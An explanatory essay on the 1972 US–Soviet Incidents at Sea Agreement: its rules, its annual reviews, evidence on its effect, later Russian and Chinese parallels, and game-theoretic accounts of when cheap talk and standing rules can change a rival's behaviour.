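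**Articles IV and V** cover aviation. Pilots must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships, or drop objects near them that could be a hazard. The pass that ended in the Essex crash would have been hard to reconcile with these rules, although the agreement sets no minimum height. Ships must signal when they are about to launch or land aircraft. Aircraft flying in darkness should show navigation lights where feasible.

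**Article VI** requires each side to warn of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile firings. Each side gives these warnings, as a rule, three to five days ahead through the ordinary radio broadcasts to mariners, so everyone at sea can hear them, including fishing boats.

**Article VII** requires the two navies to exchange information on collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to its country's embassies. The US Navy gives its information to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy gives its own to the American attaché in Moscow. After the Walker collisions, the complaint had gone from the State Department to the Soviet embassy and then into the newspapers, but under Article VII such a complaint could pass from one naval officer to another.

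**Articles VIII to X** cover the agreement's duration and review. The agreement runs for three years at a time and renews automatically unless one side withdraws. The two sides meet every year to review it, and the committee on fixed distances was to hold its first meeting within six months. McKinney notes that Winkler considers the attachés and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's longevity.

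The agreement did not provide for a court, inspectors or penalties. A navy that broke a rule could expect a complaint, photographs of the incident and an uncomfortable discussion at the next annual meeting.

### Talking with flags and lights

Most Soviet and American officers could not speak each other's language, and a garbled radio call between ships a few hundred yards apart could be dangerous. The agreement therefore relied on the International Code of Signals, which merchant ships and navies already used. The code assigns fixed meanings to letters and groups of letters and numbers. The letter U, for example, warns a ship that it is running into danger. A ship can send a signal by flags or flashing light, and the signalman on the other ship looks it up in a codebook in his own language.

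The ordinary code had few signals for military operations, so the agreement allowed the navies to try out additional ones. IR1 means "I am engaged in oceanographic operations", and IR4 reports salvage work. UY1 announces that a ship is preparing to launch or recover aircraft on a stated course. Officers have to choose signals from a list, which leaves little room for insults such as the Soviet accusation of "hooligans action" in a 1967 message to the Hornet.

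A code is only useful if the people on watch know it. The British–Russian protocol of 2021 added a signal, ZF1, for proposing that two ships practice exchanging signals, and another for ending the exercise. Hotline operators had practiced in a similar way since 1963, sending test messages such as the rules of golf.

### A carrier turns into the wind

Suppose an American carrier is heading north at 15 knots, and a Soviet destroyer is shadowing it 1,500 yards off its right-hand, or starboard, side. A 10-knot wind is blowing from the east. The carrier's aircraft need about 30 knots of wind along the deck to take off, so it has to turn east and speed up to 20 knots. The destroyer is directly in its way, and at 20 knots the carrier would cover the 1,500 yards in just over two minutes.

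Under the usual rule for crossing ships, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. A ship shadowing a carrier could therefore stay to its starboard, claim the right of way and disrupt the carrier's turn while appearing to obey the law. In the 1960s, the Americans responded by sending an escort like the Walker to force the shadowing ship aside, but the 1972 rules offered another way to handle the encounter.

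| Stage | What the carrier does | What the destroyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | Holds its course | Follows at a safe distance and does not aim its weapons |
| About five minutes ahead | Signals that it will launch aircraft on an easterly course | Acknowledges and starts to move out of the way |
| The turn | Turns east and shows the shapes or lights of a ship that cannot easily give way | Drops back behind the carrier without crossing its bow |
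| Flying | Holds its course and speed | Stays clear, but may keep watching and taking photographs |
| Afterwards | Signals its next turn | Returns to its shadowing position |

The destroyer loses almost nothing by cooperating, since it can watch the flying just as well from behind. The signal gives its captain time to move, and he learns from it that the carrier turning toward him is not trying to run him down. He can check the message within minutes by watching whether the carrier turns at the signaled time and launches aircraft.

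If the destroyer stays where it is, the carrier's captain must still avoid a collision. He repeats the signal, sounds the danger blasts and, if necessary, abandons the turn and launches late. His crew films the destroyer and records the positions and times, and the US Navy then raises the matter through the attaché. This process is slow and unsatisfying for a captain with aircraft waiting on deck, but he does not have to choose between giving up his operation for good and using force.

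### Adding merchant ships in 1973

The original agreement did not protect merchant and fishing ships. The committee it created noticed this gap at its first meeting. The two governments then signed a protocol in Washington on 22 May 1973, which took effect the same day, according to the catalogue entry for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1973). Under it, each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships.

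This mattered especially to Moscow. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from about two million tons of cargo capacity at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and would have been an easy target in a confrontation with Western navies. Henry Kissinger later wrote that in the spring of 1972, when the incidents agreement was nearly finished, the White House considered harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba. The protocol also addressed Gorshkov's old complaint about American jets. It did not give merchant captains all the duties in the 1972 text, which remained an agreement between navies.

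### What the negotiators left out

The rules covered only the high seas. They did not settle how a warship should behave in waters claimed by a coastal state, a question on which the two governments disagreed and which later caused trouble in the Black Sea. They also did not limit the number or type of ships, or where on the high seas either navy could send them. The agreement did not ban hazardous lasers, though Raynova finds such a ban in many later incidents agreements between other countries. A separate 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities covered lasers and named the radio frequencies that ships and aircraft should use to reach each other.

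The agreement required surface ships to warn others when they were exercising with a submerged submarine. Its largest omission was rules for how two submerged submarines should avoid each other. Smith reports that the United States insisted on leaving these rules out.

The rules for surface ships all depend on each captain being able to see the other and being willing to be seen. A submarine stays safe by hiding, and signaling its intentions would reveal its position, so a captain secretly trailing a rival could not announce that he was about to turn. Even a complaint through the attachés would have revealed where a navy's submarine had been and how well it could track the other one. The United States had good reason to guard that information, since part of its nuclear force was at sea in submarines.

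If the Soviets had insisted on rules for submarines, the talks would probably have failed or gone on for years, because intelligence agencies and nuclear planners would have demanded a say in every line. Leaving submarines out limited the talks to things that officers on both sides could see, photograph and discuss without revealing secrets. But it also meant that submarines carrying nuclear reactors and sometimes nuclear weapons could still collide underwater, and the two navies had no agreed rule for avoiding it.

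## Did the 1972 agreement make encounters at sea safer?

Most people who have studied the agreement think it made encounters at sea safer, but the numbers behind that judgment are poor. Incidents between the two navies are usually said to have fallen from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, repeats this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, but does not explain who counted the incidents or how dangerous an encounter had to be to be included.

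Winkler's book is better documented, but its numbers seem less encouraging. According to a review of *Incidents at Sea*, he lists some 250 hostile encounters with the Soviet Union and its allies between 1945 and 1972, and over 300 reportable incidents since then with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. Over the years the book covers, that is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. The two counts are hard to compare because the earlier one includes the air clashes of the 1940s and 1950s, and the later one includes incidents with the Chinese navy. The agreement probably also increased reporting, since captains who could complain through the attachés had a reason to record encounters they might previously have ignored.

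Winkler counts nine incidents a year and McVadon a hundred, so they cannot be counting the same kind of event. McVadon's figure presumably includes many minor encounters. A good measure would divide the number of incidents by the number of times the fleets met, because two navies that stay apart will have few collisions whatever their rules. Nobody seems to have published such a figure.

The agreement's apparent effect also depends on the year in which the comparison starts. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) describes a marked drop in incidents from late 1968 through 1969, before there was an agreement. The number rose again in 1970, the year of a Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels. A comparison that starts in 1970 or 1971 therefore starts after a rise, and some of the later fall might have happened without the agreement.

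Officials who could see the classified reports agreed that incidents had become less frequent. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lehman was not neutral, since his navy had to make the agreement work, but he was also expanding the fleet to face the Soviet one and had little reason to exaggerate the improvement. Also in 1985, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones titled an article on the agreement "A Quiet Success for Arms Control".

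### How the annual review worked

The best evidence comes from the yearly meetings, where each navy told the other what it objected to. Before the first meeting, held in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. The airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Winkler recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it yet. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

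Material for the annual meeting was stamped for American and Soviet eyes only. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler quotes Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s. Schoette heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and say that the pilot would be punished, which Schoette called unheard of in arms control talks. The admiral could admit this because newspapers would not report it.

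Lehman said that both sides changed their behavior in response to complaints. At a news conference three weeks after the 1983 review, he said that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped." He said the Soviets had also complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers flying toward US exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures. Winkler reports these remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Lehman did not identify the Soviet practices, so outsiders can't check his claim against a list of incidents. Still, an official who only wanted to boast would probably not have mentioned the American concession.

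The 1980 review went ahead, but Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, had considered postponing it. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan a few months earlier, and in April the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship sent to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that if the meeting were postponed, Moscow could claim the United States had breached the agreement. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with complaints like these.

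Cifrino won, and the delegation flew to Moscow in May. To show displeasure over the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans declined the lavish outings of earlier years. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not carried out the invasion. The Americans also scaled back the outings they gave Soviet visitors, who had toured New York and Newport in 1979 but in 1981 visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia.

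The only long delay of those years came in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, in East Germany. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's review from May to November.

### Rules, détente, experience or distance

Several other things changed around 1972, and any of them could have reduced the number of incidents.

Détente, the easing of relations that led to the summit where Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement, could also have made encounters safer. It probably helped to get the agreement signed at all. But if friendlier relations had been keeping the ships apart, the old behavior should have returned after 1979. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that the two fleets met more often in the 1980s as relations soured, yet their conduct stayed correct and professional, with small exceptions. Earlier, during détente,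 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in the Middle East war of October 1973, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them.

Soviet captains also gained experience. The Soviet navy had worried about the young officers commanding its new ships, and ten years at sea must have taught them a good deal. But such learning is slow, and if McVadon's figures are even roughly right, most of the drop came within two years. Better shiphandling would also have done little to stop crews from deliberately staging mock attacks and shining searchlights.

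Changed deployments are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline in incidents. According to Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler attributed the incidents of the 1960s partly to the Vietnam War, which kept American and Soviet ships near one another. American forces left that war in 1973, and their departure may explain some of the decline in the Pacific. This explanation fits the 1980s less well. According to a commentary from CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, the Soviet navy was then expanding its operations in the eastern Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean and the Persian Gulf. Lehman was nevertheless still reporting fewer incidents than in the 1960s.

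Détente, experience and distance would have reduced all kinds of harassment gradually. They don't explain why a particular kind would stop after a complaint about it, as Lehman and several admirals said happened. Michishita, Swartz and Winkler accordingly call the agreement a successful "behavior modification regime" in *Lessons of the Cold War in the Pacific*. Nearly all of this evidence comes from American participants, which weakens it. Nobody knows how many incidents the rules prevented without a complaint.

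### Two tests, in 1983 and 1988

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested using the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summarized the protest as "cut it out" and said the Soviets complied.

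At the 1984 review, Kurth found the Soviet officers open about what had happened and anxious to save the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, another delegate, attributed this to the standing the agreement gave the Soviet navy among the armed services. So the rules did not stop Soviet ships from interfering when Moscow had something to hide, but Soviet admirals had their own reason to end the interference. The ships might also have interfered less as the search wound down, even without a protest.

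The second test involved a question the 1972 negotiators had not addressed. On 12 February 1988 two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. They were asserting the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross such waters peacefully without stopping. According to Pedrozo, Moscow held that warships needed its permission first. Two Soviet frigates came alongside and deliberately bumped the American ships, doing little damage.

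The agreement's rules for avoiding accidents were of little use against a collision that one side intended. But Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, reports that admirals from both navies discussed the bumping frankly at the agreement's annual meeting four months later and made recommendations to their governments. In September 1989 the two governments jointly declared that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without notice or permission.

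Griffiths and Pedrozo draw different lessons from this. Griffiths credits the professional channel, and adds that the captains could talk to each other during the confrontation, so each government's message got across without anyone being hurt. Pedrozo credits the two countries' shared interest in sailing their ocean-going navies anywhere, which meant the Soviet Union gained more from a liberal rule than it lost off Crimea. Pedrozo's explanation seems to account better for the terms of the settlement, because Moscow would not have accepted a rule that hurt its own fleet, however frankly the admirals spoke. The admirals' talks may help explain why the settlement took only nineteen months.

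### Close passes, and no known review since 2021

Russia inherited the agreement, and its pilots have repeatedly tested it since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. They flew close to the destroyer USS Donald Cook in April 2014 and again in April 2016 (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). In February 2017, an attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover that distance in under a second. That November, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

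The navies were still holding reviews. According to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, they met in Moscow on 8 June 2016, two months after the second Donald Cook episode, and again in July 2017. Close passes followed both meetings. The Americans surely complained, but the practice did not stop in the way Lehman had described. In 2016 Winkler called such episodes rare hiccups in a 44-year record, and they were few compared with the 1960s. But a government that wants to show anger near its own coast can still order a low pass, knowing that the penalty is only an awkward meeting.

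The latest publicly recorded review took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) notes that the pandemic prevented a review in 2020 and that the previous one was in July 2019. There is no public record of the delegations meeting since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They may have met privately, although both navies publicized earlier reviews. Moss also mentions earlier gaps of several years between reviews.

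The agreement appears to be in force. In December 2023 Winkler described it as still in place. Its latest three-year renewal date was 25 May 2026, and neither government is known to have given notice of withdrawal. Russia still finds agreements of this kind useful, at least in diplomatic arguments. In October 2026 its embassy in Copenhagen complained that Denmark had refused to discuss one, and said that Russia had long had such agreements with many NATO countries. *Denmark Rejects Russia's Proposal on Preventing Incidents at Sea* (Kartashov, 2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper, reports the embassy's claim that a Danish helicopter came within ten meters of a Russian warship in June. In September another Russian warship fired two signal flares toward a Danish helicopter.

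Other contacts have partly recovered. On 5 February 2026, American and Russian officials agreed to restore high-level military communication, which had been suspended since the autumn of 2021. The agreement gives the head of US European Command a direct line to the chief of the Russian general staff, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). Such a line could help after an incident, but a phone call between two generals cannot replace the annual meetings, where delegations went through a year's worth of photographs and radar plots. There would be plenty to review now, as CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war* (2026) reported in late November that violent incidents in the Black Sea had surged close to NATO territory.

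### Similar rules with China

The United States and China have built most of the same machinery in pieces, with less to show for it.

| Arrangement | Who agreed to it | Rules for close encounters | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | US and Soviet governments | Detailed | Yearly, led by naval officers |
| 1998 consultation agreement | US and Chinese defense ministries | Vague | Yearly, with a wider agenda |
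| 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | 21 Pacific navies | Voluntary signals and safety measures | No mechanism for settling disputes |
| 2014 memorandum | US and Chinese defense ministries | Detailed for ships, and for aircraft from 2015 | Through the 1998 talks |

The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement set up annual confidential talks on safety between the United States and China. The American delegation, which Winkler advised, kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded too much like the Cold War. The agreement had no signals for ships to use. Redden and Saunders find that the Americans hoped to use the talks to work out procedures for captains and pilots, while the Chinese preferred to discuss wider political and military questions.

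The fatal collision off Hainan in April 2001 showed how little this helped pilots. Griffiths points out that the Chinese pilot had communicated only by hand signals, which the American crew couldn't interpret, and that the two sides had no agreed radio frequencies or codes. Pedrozo records special talks under the agreement in Guam that September and in Beijing in December, so Griffiths goes too far when he says there was no forum for a candid inquest. The talks settled little because the two governments still disagreed about the flights themselves.

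The 2014 code gave Pacific navies a common set of ship-to-ship signals, which they had lacked. They had considered a regional version of the 1972 agreement in 1994 and given up, but kept the idea of shared signals. At Qingdao in April 2014 they confirmed that they would use them. That November the American and Chinese defense ministries signed a memorandum with rules of behavior. Its passage against aiming guns or fire-control radars at the other side closely follows the 1972 text.

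American and Chinese officers still meet annually. At their latest session, held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, they reviewed the year's record under the memorandum, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The notice calls the exchange candid but gives no count of incidents. Reliable counts are scarce throughout the region. Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *Crisis Avoidance*, found that governments report selectively and have no agreed definition of a dangerous incident. The experts they consulted ranked shared reporting centers first among possible remedies.

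### Pedrozo's case against a copy

Before the 2014 rules, several American admirals and scholars had called for a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo's article argues against one, mainly on legal grounds. A coastal state has special rights to fish and minerals in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore. China claims it may also restrict foreign military surveillance there, and the United States, like most countries, disagrees. Pedrozo expected Beijing to use any negotiation to demand stand-off distances, as the Soviets had in 1971, and then to push American ships and aircraft out step by step.

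He also argues that an agreement between navies would not have applied to most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009, which came from civilian agencies and, later, from fishing boats and cargo ships. On 8 March 2009, two cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS Impeccable and then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop, while a Chinese navy ship stood by.

Pedrozo adds that a special agreement would flatter China's navy, which was no match for the American one and had no aircraft carriers in service against eleven. He also objects that it would cast the two countries as Cold War enemies and that China had broken similar promises to its neighbors. He thinks the ordinary collision rules are enough. The Walker collisions suggest otherwise, because both captains already had rules of the road to cite but their navies had nowhere to settle the argument out of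 public view.

Two years before Pedrozo wrote, Griffiths made the best case for a new mechanism. He argued that the 1972 agreement worked because it did not try to resolve strategic or political disputes. It let warships carry out opposing policies without an accident that neither government wanted, and governments need that most when they disagree. By this argument, the dispute over surveillance is a reason to have an agreement. Some of Pedrozo's other objections are out of date. By 2020 Chinese and American forces were meeting around the world, and Doshi (2020) argued that this gave both countries an equal interest in managing the risks outside Asia. He also thought the worry about Cold War comparisons no longer mattered.

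The two governments have since tried something close to what Griffiths wanted, and so far events seem to fit Pedrozo's prediction better. The code and the memorandum were both in place during the risky intercepts that the Pentagon counted between the autumns of 2021 and 2023. Pedrozo's point about civilian ships also still holds, since the 2014 code doesn't cover coast guard, commercial or private vessels. Griffiths could fairly answer that the mechanism was never properly tested, because China suspended some military talks during those two years.

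### Which conditions mattered

The absence of a sovereignty claim seems to have mattered most. The strongest evidence is the Black Sea case in 1988, when the fleets, rules and annual meetings were the same off Crimea as everywhere else. Soviet frigates still rammed American ships there, because the Soviet government believed it was defending its own sea. Nearly every serious American encounter with China happens in waters that China likewise regards as its own. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese officer, writes in the South China Morning Post's *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that this leads to deadlock, because Americans want to discuss how to make the encounters safe and the Chinese reply that the encounters should stop.

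Redden and Saunders think China creates some of the danger deliberately, hoping that riskier surveillance will persuade the United States to do less of it. They call this a "threat that leaves something to chance", a phrase from Schelling. A rule that makes encounters safer takes away that pressure, so a government using this tactic has a reason to break the rule.

The Soviet navy had the opposite incentive because both sides were vulnerable. By 1970 its intelligence ships and aircraft were working off the American coasts, as exposed to harassment as the American ones near the Soviet Union, and its merchant fleet was exposed too. The similarity of the two fleets mattered mainly because it created this balance. In 2012 Redden and Saunders found that China had little surveillance of its own to protect, and thought this might change over ten to fifteen years as its navy grew. Most of that time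 has passed and the navy has grown as they expected, but the intercepts of 2021 to 2023 suggest that China's objection to being watched at home still outweighs its interest in protecting its own forces abroad.

It is harder to tell whether professional contact or low publicity helped more, since the Soviet reviews had both. Contact alone has not been enough to prevent dangerous encounters. Russian close passes continued between the reviews of 2016 and 2017, and encounters with Chinese forces have continued even though Chinese and American officers have been meeting since 1998. Winkler thinks publicity matters more. Each side now tends to learn of an alleged offense from social media, often with video, and he doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying once it had been publicized this way, as the Soviet admiral did in private in the 1980s. He also suspects that agreements between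 defense ministries carry too little weight in Beijing, and would like the two presidents to back a new one. Their backing might make the talks harder to suspend, but it would also bring the publicity that he blames for spoiling them.

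## When can a message or a standing rule change what a rival does?

A message changes what a rival does only if the rival has some reason to believe it, and a rule does so only if each side expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, helps work out when those conditions hold. Schelling applied it to nuclear crises and shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann. The background paper for the Nobel Prize (2005) credits Schelling with turning attention away from games like chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, toward situations that mix conflict with common interests. A nuclear crisis is one of these, because both sides want to win the dispute but avoid war.

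### Why anyone believes cheap talk

Most messages between rival governments are cheap talk, meaning that sending them carries no penalty and does not bind the sender. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such messages can still be believable when the sender has no reason to lie. In its example, Sally wants to work for a company that has one demanding job and one easy one but doesn't know how able she is. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding one would overwhelm a less able Sally, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it either way, she will claim to be able whatever the truth, and the company learns nothing from her answer.

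So a listener should ask whether the sender would want the message believed even if it were false. CIA analysts reasoned this way in 1961, when they expected Moscow to believe a warning about a single lost missile but not a vague assurance of peace.

Cheap talk can also work when the sender has only a mild reason to lie, provided the messages are rough. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and Sally always wants the company to overrate her by 0.1. She would inflate an exact figure, but the company can trust her to say whether she is below or above 0.3. It would then estimate her ability at the average of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If Sally is at exactly 0.3, she would like to pass for 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. If she is below 0.3, she prefers the lower estimate, because the higher one would put her in a job she couldn't do. Governments with partly shared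 interests can likewise tell each other something roughly true.

Even when a speaker would benefit from honesty, the listener may ignore her. If the company ignores Sally, she has no reason to say anything informative, and so ignoring her is sensible. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect this of people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but it is more plausible between governments that have spent years accusing each other of lying.

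### Two sides that would rather not fight

Suppose two governments in a crisis must each decide whether to hold or attack, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one government's payoff, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best result for both. But a government that holds while its rival attacks gets the worst result, and attacking protects it from that. Let p be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is then worth 4p on average, and attacking is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding is better when 4p is more than 1 + 2p, which is when p is more than 1/2. So a government should hold if it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold, but attack if it thinks the chance is 40 percent, even though it would much rather have peace.

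Each side's doubts increase the other's. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side fears what the other side fears. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models how far this can go. Suppose a government loses between 0 and 10 units by attacking, with every value equally likely, and only that government knows the amount. If it attacks, it also gains 1 unit if its rival holds back. If it holds back and the rival attacks, it loses 12.

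One government in ten has a cost below 1 and will attack whatever it expects. A government with a cost of 2 would rather keep the peace, but when it faces a one-in-ten risk of attack, it loses 1.2 units on average by holding and 1.1 by attacking, so it attacks too. About a fifth of governments now attack, and the higher risk leads others to join them. The share climbs to 33 percent, then 46, 61, 77, 95 and finally 100. If a government caught unprepared lost 6 units instead of 12, the share would stop rising at 20 percent.

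A believable promise to hold could interrupt this. In the simple game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the rival will hold if the promise raises the chance it assigns to the other side holding from 40 to 60 percent. Farrell and Rabin call such a promise self-committing. A government that thinks its rival believes the promise expects the rival to hold, so it gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it.

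Both governments holding is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. But Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) argues that a government that intends to attack would also promise to hold, because it gets 3 if the rival holds and only 1 if the rival attacks. If everyone promises peace, the rival learns nothing from a promise, and the estimate stays at 40 percent. In 1935, for example, Hitler signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) counts it among the treaties he did not intend to respect.

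The promise does not have to be perfectly reliable, though. Suppose the rival initially sees a 40 percent chance that the government intends to hold, and every government that intends to hold promises to do so. If only two-thirds of governments that intend to attack make the same promise, the chance that a government making it is sincere is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3), or 1/2. So the promise works if more than a third of attackers would not make it, perhaps because they fear damage to their reputation.

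Another reply, from Farrell, depends on timing. A government that has already decided to attack gains by lying, but one that is still undecided and expects its rival to believe the promise would only hurt itself by attacking afterward. Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* at a university in Barcelona. Students played ten rounds in pairs with changing partners, and in some sessions one member of each pair could send a written note about which option to expect. Each student earned 90 pesetas if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. A student who cooperated while the partner played safe earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game.

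| Order of events | Pairs that both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Sender writes the note, then chooses | 86 percent |
| Sender chooses, then writes the note | 38 percent |
| No note | 16 percent |

The notes clearly helped when the sender had not yet chosen. In sessions where the sender had already chosen, groups differed widely. In one group of six students, everyone cooperated after every promise, while in another they did so 3 times out of 46. The most cautious statistical test could not distinguish these sessions from those with no notes.

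Charness also tried payoffs under which breaking the promise always paid more. Most senders still promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten cooperated. This suggests that the students in the main experiment kept their promises when they expected their partners to believe them, and not simply out of honesty.

Students playing for about 60 US cents a round may behave differently from generals. The result may also depend on whether one side or both sides send messages. In an earlier experiment that Charness discusses, both players sent messages at once, and they cooperated only 42 percent of the time, although 81 percent of messages promised cooperation. Charness used the same payoffs but let only one side send messages, and 84 percent of pairs cooperated. He lists several possible reasons for the difference but doesn't choose between them.

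Baliga and Sjöström answer Aumann mathematically. In their 2004 model, as in the spiral above, a few governments that always attack can drive all the others to do the same. Talk can prevent this because governments want two things from a message. All of them want the rival to hold, but some care even more about finding out what the rival will do, so that they can do the same. Each government sends one of two messages, "I am a dove" or "I am a hawk":

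- Very tough governments, which will attack anyway, say "dove" to catch the rival off guard.
- Peaceful governments also say "dove", because it gives them the best chance of peace.
- Fairly tough governments, which want to match whatever the rival does, say "hawk". If the rival also says "hawk", both hold. If the rival says "dove", both attack.

After two "dove" messages, each government knows that its rival is either peaceful or very tough. If very tough governments are rare enough, the peaceful ones can risk holding. The probability of conflict then falls from certainty to almost zero.

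The proof shows that Aumann's objection isn't always fatal, but it would be an odd guide to diplomacy because two self-declared hawks end up at peace, while a hawk and a dove go to war. Governments would need to share this understanding of the words beforehand, and the mathematics doesn't ensure that they would. Baliga and Sjöström also show in the later essay that a third party who wants a conflict can inflame the same fears with a provocative message.

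Talk has no effect if striking first is too attractive. If the payoff from attacking a rival that holds back were 5 instead of 3, attacking would be better whatever the rival did, and both governments would know it. Baliga and Sjöström add that cheap talk cannot solve the problem of a faulty warning system. A government whose radar shows incoming missiles learns little from its rival's denial, because a real attacker would also deny launching them.

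This seems to be a problem for the hotline, which was built partly to deal with accidents and false alarms. But the other side can check the facts in some messages about accidents, and Farrell and Rabin count a message as cheap talk only if the listener can't verify it. In June 1967, Johnson could calm Soviet fears by citing the known positions of the American carriers because Soviet ships were watching them.

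### Claiming to be strong

Governments can also fight when neither fears a surprise attack. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. Suppose two sides can fight over $100, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is then worth $30 on average to each side. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so rational governments should be able to find one.

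Private information is one reason a message or a standing rule may not change what a rival does. It is what one side knows about its own strength, aims or resolve and the other side cannot check. Suppose a government claims a prize worth 100 that its rival holds, and war would do damage worth 20 to each side. A weak claimant would win with probability 0.5 and a strong one with probability 0.8, but only the claimant knows which it is. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to a weak claimant and 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to a strong one. The rival makes a single offer, and the claimant accepts if the offer is at least as good as war.

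| Rival's offer | If the claimant is weak | If the claimant is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Claimant accepts, rival keeps 70 | Claimant fights, rival expects 20 − 20 = 0 |
| 60 | Claimant accepts, rival keeps 40 | Claimant accepts, rival keeps 40 |

Let q be the probability that the claimant is strong. Offering 60 guarantees peace and leaves the rival with 40. Offering 30 leaves the rival with 70(1 − q) on average, which is more than 40 if q is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. If q is 30 percent, the low offer is worth 49 on average, so the rival makes it. Weak claimants accept and strong ones go to war. Three disputes in ten therefore end in a war that wastes 40 units, even though an offer of 60 would have prevented it.

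The strong claimant cannot convince its rival by announcing that it is strong, because a weak claimant would make the same announcement. If the rival believed it, the weak claimant's share would rise from 30 to 60. The rival learns nothing, so q stays at 30 percent and the offer stays at 30. Sending the message faster or translating it better makes no difference.

Fearon finds this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders discounted it because they knew Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it was. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because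 a pointed question would have revealed how firmly he supported Austria. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen that Germany needed a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder.

A government can also have reasons to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's recent progress. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have offered more in the negotiations. But a government that explains why its war plan will work also helps its enemy prepare for it.

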